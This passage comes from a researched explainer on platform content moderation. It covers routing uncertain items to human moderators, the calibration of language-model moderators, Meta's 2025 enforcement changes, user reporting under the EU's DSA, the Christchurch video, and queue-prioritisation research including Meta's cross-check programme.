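The platform also has to choose which part of the score range to show its moderators. Their review changes more decisions in the middle of the range than at the top, where most of the violations are. If the scores are accurate, moderators will agree with the filter on 97 of every 100 posts scored at 0.97, but will change the outcome for half of the posts scored at 0.5.

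Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues at Google compared the two policies in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). They trained classifiers on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about 10% of which were toxic, and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on a million comments from news sites, about 2.5% of which were toxic. In each run, the software could send between 0.1% and 20% of comments to a simulated moderator who always gave the right answer. It picked either the comments with the highest toxicity score *p* or those with the highest uncertainty, defined as *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 0.5.

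They call the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong *review efficiency*, and it links the model's accuracy to that of the whole system:

accuracy with review = accuracy of the model + share reviewed × review efficiency

For example, suppose a model is right about 96% of comments and sends 1% of all comments to a moderator. Overall accuracy rises to 96.4% if the model would have been wrong about 40% of the comments it sends, but only to 96.1% if it would have been wrong about 10% of them.

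Sending moderators the comments the model was uncertain about raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the review policy improved the combined system's ability to separate toxic comments from the rest more than any change of model did. When moderators reviewed a large share of comments, the toxicity policy overtook the uncertainty policy on review efficiency but not on overall system performance.

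Assuming a perfect moderator makes these results look better than a real queue's would. A score near 0.5 can mean that the model was trained on too few similar comments, and then a person can help. But it can also mean that people themselves disagree about the comment, as Kivlichan and colleagues acknowledge, and then one moderator's answer is partly luck. Their accuracy measure also gives every mistake the same weight, so misjudging a rude comment that three people saw counts as much as misjudging a death threat.

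If a platform lets software remove the highest-scoring posts by itself, the filter's uncertainty is a good way to choose which of the rest people should review. If its rules require a person to approve every removal, moderators have to see the high-scoring posts too, and Kivlichan and colleagues suggest giving them a mixture of high-scoring and uncertain posts. Neither policy finds errors that the filter makes with great confidence. For example, a copy of the Colombian cartoon was a near-perfect match, so a queue of uncertain cases would not have included it.

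### Language models are too sure of themselves

Both the thresholds and the uncertainty policy assume that the model is *calibrated*, so that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance. Platforms have begun to use large language models as moderators, and *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested whether these models' confidence can guide which items people should check. The benchmark has about 1,400 English items, half of them harmful, from seven existing safety datasets. For each item, the model decides whether to flag it and reports its confidence.

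Models doing similar jobs made opposite mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while the figures for OLMo-2-7B were 10% and 54%. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Four models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated on average, but one of them, ShieldGemma, missed half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm.

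Dividing a model's raw scores by a single number, fitted on examples with known answers, removes most of its overconfidence. This correction cut the calibration error to between roughly a third and a sixth of its original size. It helps a platform that wants its thresholds to match actual probabilities, but it doesn't help choose which items to review, because it leaves them in the same order.

To test that order, Hu removed the half of the items about which each model was least confident, as if a person had taken them over, and counted the errors among those that remained:

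| Model | Errors with no review | Errors among the more confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |

So a model's confidence does help predict whether it is right, but how much depends on the model. OLMo was still wrong about a quarter of the items it was most sure of. Before relying on a model's confidence, a platform would have to check on its own posts that the model is right more often when it is more confident. Hu also found that swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" could reverse whether Gemma and OLMo tended to flag too much or too little.

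A large platform cannot hand half of all items to human reviewers. Facebook's reviewers could open about 0.4% of posts at most, and reviewing so small a share would help much less. The balanced test also hides the base-rate problem. The lowest false-alarm rate among the general-purpose models, including those Hu ran only for reference, was 5.7%, from GPT-4.1 mini. At that rate, a filter would wrongly flag 57 million of the billion posts in the earlier example. The real number would be lower because ordinary posts are mostly easier to judge than these test items. The general-purpose models are also small and, by late 2026, old, so the best current models probably make fewer errors.

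### Meta raises the bar

In January 2025 Meta said it would let its filters decide less. Its software would keep searching for severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, but for less severe ones the company would generally wait until a user reported the post. It would also require much more confidence before removing anything, in effect raising the upper threshold for every rule.

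Meta's reason was that the filters made too many mistakes. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and that one or two of every ten removals may have been wrong. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, acknowledged that the new approach would catch less harmful material. This departed sharply from Halevy and colleagues' advice to favour recall.

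Critics such as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, replied that Meta's software had been finding most hate speech and harassment before anyone complained, so waiting for complaints would leave much of it online. Nobody is likely to report abuse in a private group whose members all enjoy abusing the same minority.

Meta said in its report for the third quarter of 2025 that weekly enforcement mistakes had fallen by more than 90% since January, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. Meta also reported precision of over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, and counted at least 36.5 million mistaken actions on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the quarter.

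Most of the improvement must have come from removing less. If one or two actions in ten were wrong before the change and about one in ten was wrong after it, the error rate at best halved. For mistakes to drop by 90%, removals would have to drop by at least 80%, assuming Meta measured mistakes the same way both times. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a report from the Danish government centre Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, cites outside evidence of a large drop. The organisation Digitalt Ansvar found that Meta cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 as a result of the new policy.

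Meta's own measurements show no general surge in the harmful material users saw. Meta reported that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation in the last quarter of 2025, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 reports the same, with two exceptions. Nudity fell on Facebook from about 0.10% of views to 0.07%, which Meta credits to language models. Violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributes to world events. Precision at the end of the period was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

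Steady prevalence is some evidence that the filters had been deleting a lot of material that was harmless or that hardly anyone saw. It is weaker evidence that the change did no harm, because a threat that only its target reads barely changes a measure based on views. The measurements also depend on how reviewers label the sample. When Meta changed reviewers' training and workflow in late 2025, measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, an apparent increase that the company attributed to those changes. In the same quarter, a software bug briefly more than doubled the number of mistaken removals.

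## Collecting reports from users

When Meta stopped searching for less severe violations in January 2025, it left its users to find most of them. A user who reports a post has already seen it and may know context that a filter could not learn from the words alone, such as that "see you after school" came from a classmate who hit them last week. Users also make different mistakes from the filter, so their reports can turn up posts that it passed with high confidence.

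Reports also save moderators time. If one post in a thousand breaks a rule, as in the earlier example, a moderator who opens a thousand posts at random will find about one violation. Opening a thousand reported posts would turn up about 200 if even one in five broke a rule. But reports come late, because somebody has to see the post first.

### From complaint to queue

A reporting form first has to establish what kind of complaint the user has. In the EU, notices of illegal content go through a separate channel from reports under the platform's rules, and even experts mix up the two. The European Commission runs a "mystery shopping" test of up to six weeks, in which non-profit and public bodies with expertise in hate speech send notices to platforms that have signed a code of conduct. The platforms promise to review at least half of the notices within 24 hours. In the first results under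 the revised code, many of the errors apparently arose because the testers used the wrong channel.

The platform then merges reports about the same item. In the second half of 2025, TikTok received 56,549 reports of illegal hate speech about 30,128 distinct items, according to Social Media Today. Merging those reports would avoid 26,421 repeat reviews, or about 220 hours of work at 30 seconds each. The merged record should keep every reporter's reason, because one person may have ticked "spam" and another may have written that she is the person in the photograph.

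Next, the platform decides which reports to review first. Notices from trusted flaggers, who get that status from a national regulator, go to the front of the queue. Trujillo and colleagues note that Snapchat says it reviews all of these notices without automation. The platform orders other reports by how serious the alleged violation is and how urgent it seems, so a user who picks the wrong category can delay the review of an emergency.

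TikTok's median response time for the hate speech reports was 3.05 hours, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok Publishes First Report on EU Hate Speech Removal*. But 11.3% of the content that users flagged was still waiting for review after 24 hours. A platform could lower its median by answering the easy reports faster while the hard ones wait as long as before.

### What reports bring in

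The table shows how many actions eight platforms attributed to notices of illegal content in their EU reports for the second half of 2025, based on data collected by Trujillo and colleagues. The last column shows how many actions platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their rules, excluding YouTube advertisements.

| Platform | After ordinary notices | After trusted flaggers' notices | On own initiative |
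|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 155,213 | 1,116 | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 89,275 | 476 | 55.9 million |
| LinkedIn | 484 | – | 4.0 million |
| Pinterest | 1,362 | 362 | 184.3 million |
| Snapchat | 2,961 | 407 | 19.8 million |
| TikTok | 95,993 | 120 | 258.7 million |
| X | 388,095 | 922 | 20.9 million |
| YouTube | 418,761 | 84 | 30.0 million |

Notices led to about 1.16 million actions, or roughly one in 650 of all actions. The EU database gives very different counts for some platforms, but even with its figure of 1.76 million for Snapchat, notices would account for only about 0.4% of actions. The first two columns leave out reports made under a platform's own rules, but the last column may include some of the actions that followed those reports.

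User reports account for a small share of removals partly because filters act first. TikTok (2025) removed more than 6.5 million videos in the first half of that year for breaking its rules on violent and hateful organisations, 98.9% of them before anyone reported them. The other 1.1% is around 70,000 videos, which the filters left up long enough for a user to report. Of the videos TikTok removed for hate speech in the second half of the year, 96.3% were removed before a report. Neither percentage includes videos that both the filters and the users missed.

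These figures count actions rather than notices received, so they don't show what share of notices the platforms upheld. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021) gives some idea from an older test, in which platforms removed 62.5% of the content that testers reported as illegal hate speech, ranging from 49.8% on Twitter to 80.1% on TikTok. They reviewed 81% of the notices within 24 hours, down from 90.4% the year before. Specialised organisations send the notices in these tests, so the removal rate for ordinary users' notices is probably lower.

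The share upheld also depends on whether one counts reports or items. Suppose TikTok had removed 10,000 of the 30,128 items, and those items had received 30,000 of the reports. The share upheld would be 33% if TikTok counted items and 53% if it counted reports.

Evidence comparing ordinary users with trusted flaggers is limited. INACH's *Fact sheet No. 7*, undated and published by a network of groups that fight online hate, calls trusted status "the primary tool" for getting illegal content removed. YouTube didn't tell people who reported a comment what it had decided, and Facebook declined to reassess cases because it was short of reviewers. INACH argues that this discourages users from reporting. The complaint is plausible, though it comes from organisations with an interest in trusted status, and some of the practices have probably changed since.

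Trusted flaggers are also too few to replace ordinary users. They prompted about 3,500 actions across the eight platforms in six months, compared with 1.15 million after ordinary notices. On TikTok they prompted fewer than one a day. Trujillo and colleagues cite research describing how flaggers' limited resources make it hard for them to report effectively without causing platforms to remove too much.

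### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live for 17 minutes. According to Facebook's account in *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), the video had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and none of those viewers reported it. A reporter disputed this, according to Business Insider. By Facebook's count, the first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. The video had about 4,000 views by the time Facebook removed it, within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police.

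Facebook's classifiers had not flagged the live video of the New Zealand attack. Rosen explained in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that the classifiers needed thousands of examples to learn from, and such attacks were too rare to provide that many. The footage also resembled live streams of video games. If the software had flagged thousands of those, reviewers might have missed the real emergencies.

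When the first report arrived, Facebook gave it too low a priority. The company fast-tracked reports about videos that were still live, because emergency services might be able to intervene. It also fast-tracked reports about recently ended broadcasts, but only if the user chose suicide as the reason. The first reporter and several later ones chose other reasons, so their reports went through different procedures. Facebook said it would reconsider which categories qualified for faster review.

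Before Facebook knew about the video, a user of 8chan, a message board popular with far-right extremists, had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after they were posted. Of the copies Facebook found, fingerprint matching and related tools therefore stopped about 80% before anyone could watch them there. Facebook did not say how many people watched the other 300,000, and its counts leave out copies it never found.

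Matching was difficult because the copies differed. Facebook counted over 800 visually distinct versions. Some people edited the video to get past the filters, while others filmed a television or recorded their screens, often without trying to evade the filters. Facebook also began matching the soundtrack, which could identify a copy even when the picture had changed too much to match.

Some people suggested delaying live broadcasts, as television stations sometimes do. Rosen replied that Facebook carried millions of broadcasts a day, too many for a delay to help, and that a delay would also hold up user reports. The first objection is strong because nobody could watch millions of broadcasts during the delay. The second matters less here because no live viewers sent reports.

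### Seeing, objecting and saying so

Reporting works only if somebody sees the item, objects to it and can easily tell the platform. A rough formula for the number of reports is:

expected reports = views × share of viewers who object × share of those who complete a report

If any of the three is close to zero, the platform will receive almost no reports, however harmful the item is. If one in ten viewers would report a live massacre, the chance that none of 200 viewers reports it is less than one in a billion. Even if only one in a hundred would, the chance is about 13%. Some of the Christchurch views may have lasted only a few seconds, but the more likely explanation for the lack of reports is that many of the viewers sympathised with the gunman or came expecting violence. Someone had posted a link to the stream on 8chan, and VICE News reported that one viewer copied the video and shared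 it there.

The person an item harms often never sees it. If pupils pass around a faked nude picture of a classmate in a group chat, she can't report a picture she hasn't seen, and those who can see it may be enjoying it. Fraud victims do see the item but don't object to it, because a scam works only on people who don't recognise it.

This also makes the number of reports a poor measure of abuse. Social Media Today says that reports of bullying and harassment on Facebook in the EU fell by about 30% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while reports of hate speech fell by about 19%. Users may have encountered less abuse, spent less time on Facebook or given up on reporting. Reports of terrorist content on Instagram rose by almost 38%, and the cause of that increase is just as unclear.

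### Organised false reporting

People can also report items that they know break no rule. If a platform automatically hides any post that gets 50 complaints, 50 people acting together can hide any post they choose. Automatic hiding is attractive when moderators are scarce, but it treats the complaints as independent, when they may all come from members of one group chat.

If a platform merges all reports about a post and has a moderator judge it once, a group targeting an account loses most of the advantage of its numbers, because 500 complaints about one post lead to only one review. But if the group spreads 500 complaints across 500 of the account's posts, merging doesn't reduce the work, and moderators need more than four hours to review them at 30 seconds each. They will also make some mistakes, so the account is likely to lose a few posts even if all 500 are harmless.

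A platform can give less weight to reporters whose complaints it usually rejects. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to suspend, after a warning, the handling of notices from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones. But a reporter's record is an imperfect guide. New accounts don't have one, and someone who keeps reporting real abuse in a language the moderators read badly will build up a poor one.

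Outsiders can't tell from the EU database how common false reporting is. When a moderator rejects a false report, the platform restricts nothing and so files no statement of reasons. If the report succeeds, the platform files a statement that looks like any other.

### Meta's reporting forms

Even a viewer who objects may give up before completing the form. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (24 October 2025) included a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram lacked a simple way to report illegal content. The Commission objected to unnecessary steps and to "dark patterns", design tricks that steer users away from what they want to do. It called the design "confusing and dissuading", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and thought it might make Meta's tools for flagging and removing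 illegal content ineffective. Ireland's media regulator had passed on dozens of user complaints.

Meta denied breaking the law. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Meta said it had changed its reporting tools since the DSA took effect and was confident that they complied.

A year later Meta agreed to change them again. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made the company's promises legally binding and gave it four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The details are in EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026):

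- users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks, instead of 11 to 20;
- Meta will fill in the item's address and the name of a signed-in user;
- users will choose a common category, such as fraud or illegal goods, instead of writing a legal explanation;
- Meta will clearly separate notices of illegal content from reports under its own rules;
- it will drop manipulative wording, such as prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting.

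The number of clicks could matter a lot. If 5% of users gave up at each click (an invented rate), 90% would get through two clicks, 57% through 11 and 36% through 20. The promise covers only reaching the tool, and users will still have to complete the form.

Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026) points out that easier forms don't guarantee better decisions afterwards. The Commission told her that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), the Commission can open new proceedings, and other parts of the investigation continue, including those on political content and deceptive advertising.

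The advertising part moved forward three days later. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission said that millions of scam advertisements had been shown billions of times in the EU, and that Meta had not given users adequate tools to report the ones they recognised. The Commission wants users to be able to report suspected scams easily in large numbers. Meta can reply before the Commission decides, and could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

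## Choosing which items moderators review first

If Meta's simpler forms bring in more reports, its moderators will have a longer queue and no more hours to work through it. On a large platform, more items join the queue than moderators can open, so the queue's order determines how long each item waits and which items nobody ever opens.

Reviewing the oldest items first works badly. If 1,000 posts join the queue each day and moderators can review 800, the backlog grows by 200 a day. After 20 days it holds 4,000 posts, and a new post must wait five days for review. By then, most of the people who will ever see the post have already seen it. A rule-breaking post does harm each time somebody views it, so the harm from leaving it in the queue depends on how fast it is gaining views.

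### Three ranking rules

Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, describe three rules that platforms use to rank a queue. LinkedIn has ranked posts by the probability that they break a rule. Meta has multiplied that probability by the number of views in the last period. Platforms can also multiply it by the number of views they expect the post to get from now on. The three rules can disagree completely, as these invented posts show:

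| Post | Probability of violation | Views in the last hour | Expected further views | Probability × recent views | Probability × further views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult in a small group | 0.9 | 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 900 |
| Rumour that is fading | 0.3 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 600 | 450 |
| Clip that is starting to spread | 0.2 | 500 | 20,000 | 100 | 4,000 |

If moderators rank items only by the probability of a violation, they may start with an insult that few people will see. If they rank by recent views, they may start with a rumour that most of its audience has already seen. Ranking by expected views would have them start with a clip that is forecast to reach many people, which is the best choice of the three if the forecast is right.

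Moderators can prevent only the views that a reported post has yet to get. Ignoring future views has therefore become harder to justify since Meta began to rely more on user reports, even though forecasts of popularity are often wrong.

All three rules give a rude joke and a death threat the same priority if they have the same score and audience. A platform can correct for this by multiplying each post's priority by a severity weight.

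### When it pays to wait

Gocmen and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in May 2025 and was last revised in November 2026, argue that all three rules neglect the option of waiting to see whether a post spreads. In their example, one text post and one video join the queue in every period, and moderators can review only one post per period. An unreviewed post does harm for up to five periods:

| Post | Harm in its first period | Harm in each of the next four | Total if nobody reviews it |
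|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Video that fades | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Video that spreads | 3 | 6 | 27 |

Half of the videos spread, but in the first period nobody can tell which. A post that a moderator reviews on arrival does no harm.

A new video does 3 units of harm immediately, compared with 2 for a text post. Over its lifetime, the video does an average of (3 + 27) ÷ 2 = 15 units, compared with 10 for the text post. Whether the moderator ranks items by current harm or expected harm, they therefore review every new video and never review the text posts. Each text post does 10 units of harm, so the average harm is 10 per period.

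Now suppose the moderator leaves each new video for one period, which always costs 3. Half the time, the video turns out to be spreading. The moderator then reviews it, and that period's new text post goes unreviewed and costs 10. The other half of the time, the video has faded, so the moderator reviews the new text post instead and it costs nothing. The average cost per period is:

3 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 8

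Waiting cuts the harm by a fifth because the moderator no longer spends half of all reviews on videos that are about to fade. A perfect forecast would cut it further, to 6.5. The moderator would review each spreading video on arrival, leaving a harm of 10 from the neglected text, and would otherwise review the text, leaving a harm of 3 from the fading video.

To turn this into a ranking, Gocmen and colleagues put a price on a review, equal to the harm that the moderator could have prevented by spending the time on another post. A post's rank, or index, is then:

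index = harm this period + expected later harm, capped at the price of a review

The cap exists because the platform can still review the post later. However much harm the post might eventually do, waiting one more period adds at most that period's harm and the work of reviewing it in the next.

In the example, the value placed on a review is 10, the harm that a moderator prevents by reviewing a new text post. A new text post has an index of 2 + 8 = 10. A new video has an index of 3 + ½ × 10 = 8, because the later harm of a spreading video counts as 10 instead of 24. A video that has started to spread has an index of 6 + 10 = 16. The moderator should therefore review spreading videos first, then new text posts, then new videos, which is the waiting policy. The paper proves that on a platform with too few reviewers, this method approaches the best possible result as the platform grows.

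Calculating the exact index for billions of posts would be impractical, so Gocmen and colleagues propose a simpler one:

index = probability of violation × (views in the last period + predicted further views, up to a cap)

With a cap of zero, this is the same as ranking by recent views. With no cap, it is almost the same as ranking by expected views. The cap matters for posts with a tiny chance of a huge audience. Suppose two posts are equally likely to break a rule. One will certainly get 500,000 more views, while the other has a 1% chance of getting 100 million and will otherwise get none. The second post's average is a million, so without a cap it is reviewed first. A cap of 10 million lowers that average to 100,000, so the post is reviewed second. If it does start to spread widely, a moderator can review it then.

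### How much reviewer time a better order might save

Gocmen and colleagues tested the simpler index on the daily view counts of 14,041 YouTube videos. About 100 videos joined a simulated queue in each of 500 periods, and moderators could review between 1% and 20% of them. Ranking by the index led to at least 3.6% fewer views of rule-breaking videos than ranking by recent or expected views.

The improvement looks larger when measured in reviewers' time. A platform using the index needed 11% to 20% fewer reviews to keep views of rule-breaking posts at the same level. For a company with 15,000 reviewers, that would be the work of 1,650 to 3,000 people. Moderators review the most harmful posts first, so the last few thousand reviews of the day prevent few of these views, and even a small further drop can take many more reviews.

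The simulation used real view counts but gave each video a random probability between 0 and 1 of breaking a rule. About half the queue was therefore in violation, and a video's popularity was unrelated to whether it broke a rule. On a real platform, outrage may help some rule-breaking posts spread. Platforms have little data on this because they remove such posts when they find them, so the posts stop collecting views.

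The probabilities were also perfectly calibrated, unlike the confidence of the language models Hu tested. The advantage held when the researchers added random errors to the scores, but it was smaller on artificial data designed to resemble advertisements. Daily counts are also of little use for a live broadcast, which can do most of its damage within an hour. Two of the four authors work at Meta, which sponsored the research. The savings are a good reason for a platform to try the index on its own queue, but they don't show how many hours it would save there.

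### Keeping items out of the queue

A platform can also shorten waits by sending fewer items to moderators. Under the fixed thresholds described in the previous sections, an item's score determines whether it goes to review, no matter how many items are already waiting. Lykouris and Weng instead propose sending an item to review only if the error that the review is expected to prevent is greater than the delay it causes for other items.

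The first step is to estimate the expected harm from the software's own decision. Suppose half of the comments in an argument about football are insults and half are banter, and either mistake does 1 unit of harm per hour. Whatever the software does, the expected harm is 0.5 units per hour. Now suppose 10% of posts containing an ambiguous phrase are offers to sell drugs. Leaving up an offer of drugs does 20 units of harm per hour, and removing an innocent post does 5. Leaving such posts up does 0.1 × 20 = 2 units of harm per hour on average, and removing them does 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The software should therefore leave them up, with an expected harm of 2 units per hour.

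If people view each post for ten hours, reviewing a football comment prevents a loss of 5, compared with 20 for a drug post. A platform that sends moderators only posts with scores near 0.5 would still choose the football comments.

The second step is to estimate the delay. Lykouris and Weng use the number of similar posts already waiting, multiplied by a weight that puts it on the same scale as the loss. If that weight is 1, football comments join the queue only while fewer than five are waiting, and drug posts only while fewer than 20 are. When a cup final brings a surge of insults, the software starts deciding most of them without a moderator.

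Lykouris and Weng prove a limit on how much worse this method can do than an idealised system with the same reviewers. The limit grows with the square root of the time posts stay in view, so it rises tenfold if posts stay in view 100 times longer. With only software or only people, the same increase can widen the gap a hundredfold. Like Kivlichan and colleagues' experiment, the proof assumes that moderators make no mistakes, so real reviews would prevent somewhat less error.

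### Labels only for the items it sends

Because the classifier learns from moderators' decisions, the choice of which posts they review also affects how it scores later posts. Suppose drug sellers start calling their product "broccoli" and the classifier gives their posts low scores. Moderators won't see these posts unless users report them, so without reports the classifier gets no examples that would correct the error. The platform may take the lack of removals as a sign that the classifier is working well.

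One remedy is to assume that misjudging an unfamiliar kind of post would do as much harm as the evidence allows. More of these posts then join the queue, and moderators' labels improve the estimates. Lykouris and Weng show that this is not enough, because it counts only the benefit of getting the current post right and ignores how a label improves the software's decisions about every similar post that follows.

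If a platform reserved a fixed number of moderators for labelling, it would have too many on some days and too few on others. Lykouris and Weng instead add a separate queue to their method. If the labels so far leave real doubt about whether the software should keep or remove a certain kind of post, one example goes into this queue, and moderators review it first. The queue never holds more than one post, so it delays the others very little.

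This works only if the software can detect that a post is unfamiliar. If it can't distinguish posts about "broccoli" from the thousands of cookery posts that moderators have already approved, it won't send them for review. Random samples, which platforms draw mainly to measure what they missed, can pick up such posts because they don't depend on how the software classifies them.

### The cost of keeping everyone busy

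Even when moderators can keep up with a queue on average, items wait much longer if the moderators have no spare capacity. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to test changes before making them. The simulator replayed past review tasks, reviewers' working hours and the number of views posts received while waiting.

In one example, reviewers in Texas handled one queue, and reviewers in India and the Philippines handled two others. Managers wanted to know what would happen if they moved one of those two queues to Texas:

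| | Hours available | Hours of work | Share of time in use | Average turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 1,660 | 1,601 | 96.4% | 189 seconds |
| After the move | 1,660 | 1,653 | 99.6% | 1,343 seconds |

The workload rose by about 3%, but the average turnaround, the time from joining the queue to a final decision, rose from about 3 minutes to 22. Posts arrive in bursts, and moderators catch up when fewer arrive. The move cut their spare time from 59 hours to 7, so each burst took far longer to clear. In simple models of queues, waiting time is roughly inversely proportional to the share of time that is spare. Here spare time fell to about an eighth and turnaround rose sevenfold, close to what those models predict.

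The 59 spare hours kept the average turnaround at about three minutes. For urgent reports, such as suicide threats, that speed is a strong reason to give moderators less work than they could finish. If moderators cannot keep up with the queue, they have no spare time, and the platform has to choose which posts to leave unreviewed.

### How strict priority starves a queue

Large platforms divide posts into many queues by language, type of violation and so on. The simplest way to share moderators among them is to rank the queues and always take the next post from the highest one that isn't empty. Suppose moderators can open 1,000 posts a day and the platform ranks terrorism above harassment and harassment above fraud. If 700 posts arrive in the terrorism queue each day, 400 in harassment and 500 in fraud, moderators will clear the terrorism queue, open 300 harassment posts and never get to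 fraud.

A platform can prevent this by giving each queue a share of moderators' time. Makhijani and colleagues compared time-sharing with strict priority in a simulation of 51 queues, divided into groups A, B and C. A and C held most of the posts worth reviewing, judged by the harm a review would prevent for the time it took. Under strict priority, moderators worked through A, then B, then C. Time-sharing gave 60% of reviews to A and C together, taking A before C, and 40% to B.

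When moderators were scarce, strict priority prevented more harm than sharing because moderators spent most of their time on queue A. With more moderators, sharing prevented more harm because they reached the valuable posts in queue C sooner. But posts in queue A waited longer under sharing, so a platform that adopts it has to accept slower responses in its most urgent queue or handle some very urgent posts separately.

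The same problem can arise within a queue if a post with a low rank keeps getting overtaken by newer ones. Facebook's engineers tested a formula that raises a post's rank as it waits:

priority = probability that the post needs urgent escalation + *α* × a score that grows with waiting time

If the second part adds 0.1 per hour, a post with a probability of 0.1 will overtake new posts with a probability of 0.9 after eight hours. With a larger *α*, fewer posts miss their deadline, but the urgent ones wait longer.

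Boosting a topic also takes moderators' time away from other posts. In another simulation, the aim was for moderators to see as many of the most widely viewed posts as possible, with extra weight for posts about politics, health and COVID-19. A weight of 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain in coverage of those topics, with only a modest loss of overall coverage. A much higher weight would have achieved the rest of the gain, but with growing losses in coverage of other posts.

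### Cross-check, Meta's queue for prominent accounts

Meta also runs a queue called cross-check, which has a different purpose. It holds posts that software or a moderator has already judged to break a rule, so they can be reviewed again in case that judgement was wrong. The posts stay up while they wait.

The public learned the programme's extent in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*, the documents showed that the programme covered millions of accounts and had allowed billions of views of posts that Facebook would otherwise have taken down. Later that month, Facebook asked the Oversight Board how to choose posts for a second review, in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*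 (2021).

The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, from December 2022, describes two ways posts could qualify for extra review. Meta guaranteed it for accounts on its lists, such as those of governments, news organisations, celebrities and business partners. Their posts could go through as many as five assessments before Meta removed them. Since late 2021, other users' posts could also qualify if an automated program ranked them highly enough. The ranking was based on how sensitive the topic was, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the removal was to be a mistake, how many people would probably see the post and who had posted it.

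There is a reasonable case for such a queue. Meta was attempting to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. Wrongly removing a journalist's report from a war zone can keep important news from a large audience. The Board accepted that a system for preventing mistakes could be useful, but objected to how Meta had built this one.

Posts from listed accounts waited more than five days on average for a final decision. The average was about 12 days in the United States and about 17 in Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Meta told the Board that posts get most of their views while they are fresh, so many of the posts it removed had probably already reached most of their audience. Cross-check gave some of the slowest decisions to posts from accounts with millions of followers, although by the logic of the ranking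 rules those posts should be decided fastest.

The Board cites press reports about the Brazilian footballer Neymar, who posted intimate images of another person without consent. The video stayed up for more than a day, and people viewed it 56 million times on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It removed the video but did not disable his account, which would have been the normal penalty.

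Cross-check also left less time to review ordinary users' posts, because moderators had to deal with the listed accounts first. If nobody reached an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original decision, often a removal. When moderators did review these posts, they found that 70% to 80% broke no rule. The rate may have been lower among the posts they never reached, because the program put the most promising cases first. Even so, Meta was probably removing many posts that a second reviewer would have left up.

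The lists favoured the places where Meta earned the most per user. The United States and Canada accounted for 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists but only 9% of Facebook's monthly users. Meta had a team to enrol government officials but no comparable system for finding journalists and human rights defenders. The Oversight Board concluded that the programme served business interests more directly than human rights, and made 32 recommendations.

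Meta accepted many of the Oversight Board's recommendations at least in part. It promised to clear the backlog for listed accounts, set time targets for reviews and try to separate accounts it protected for business reasons from those it protected for human rights reasons. It said it already removed some extremely severe content before the extra review. It refused to label the protected accounts publicly, arguing that this would make them targets. It also refused to publish how many views rule-breaking posts gathered during the delay, the figure that would best show how much harm cross-check causes.

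Some of the changes later stalled. In its report for the second half of 2024, Meta said it had begun a large expansion of cross-check to protect more users from mistaken removals. As a result, it was reconsidering whether it could separate business cases from human rights cases. It had also moved its regional experts to the last stage of review, so it could no longer guarantee that earlier reviewers could take context into account.

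Meta dropped a notification step that had often delayed action against media organisations, businesses and creators. It planned to do the same for most government accounts, keeping the step only for the most sensitive ones, such as those of national leaders. The Board had asked for evidence that decisions were getting faster every quarter, but Meta's published update included no review times.

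## Carrying out one review

Each item that reaches the front of a platform's queue goes to a person, who often has less than a minute to judge it. Facebook calls this task a job. A user's complaint about a whole page may become separate jobs for individual posts, according to Makhijani and colleagues, so a moderator can end up judging a post without seeing the rest of the page.

### What the moderator sees and does

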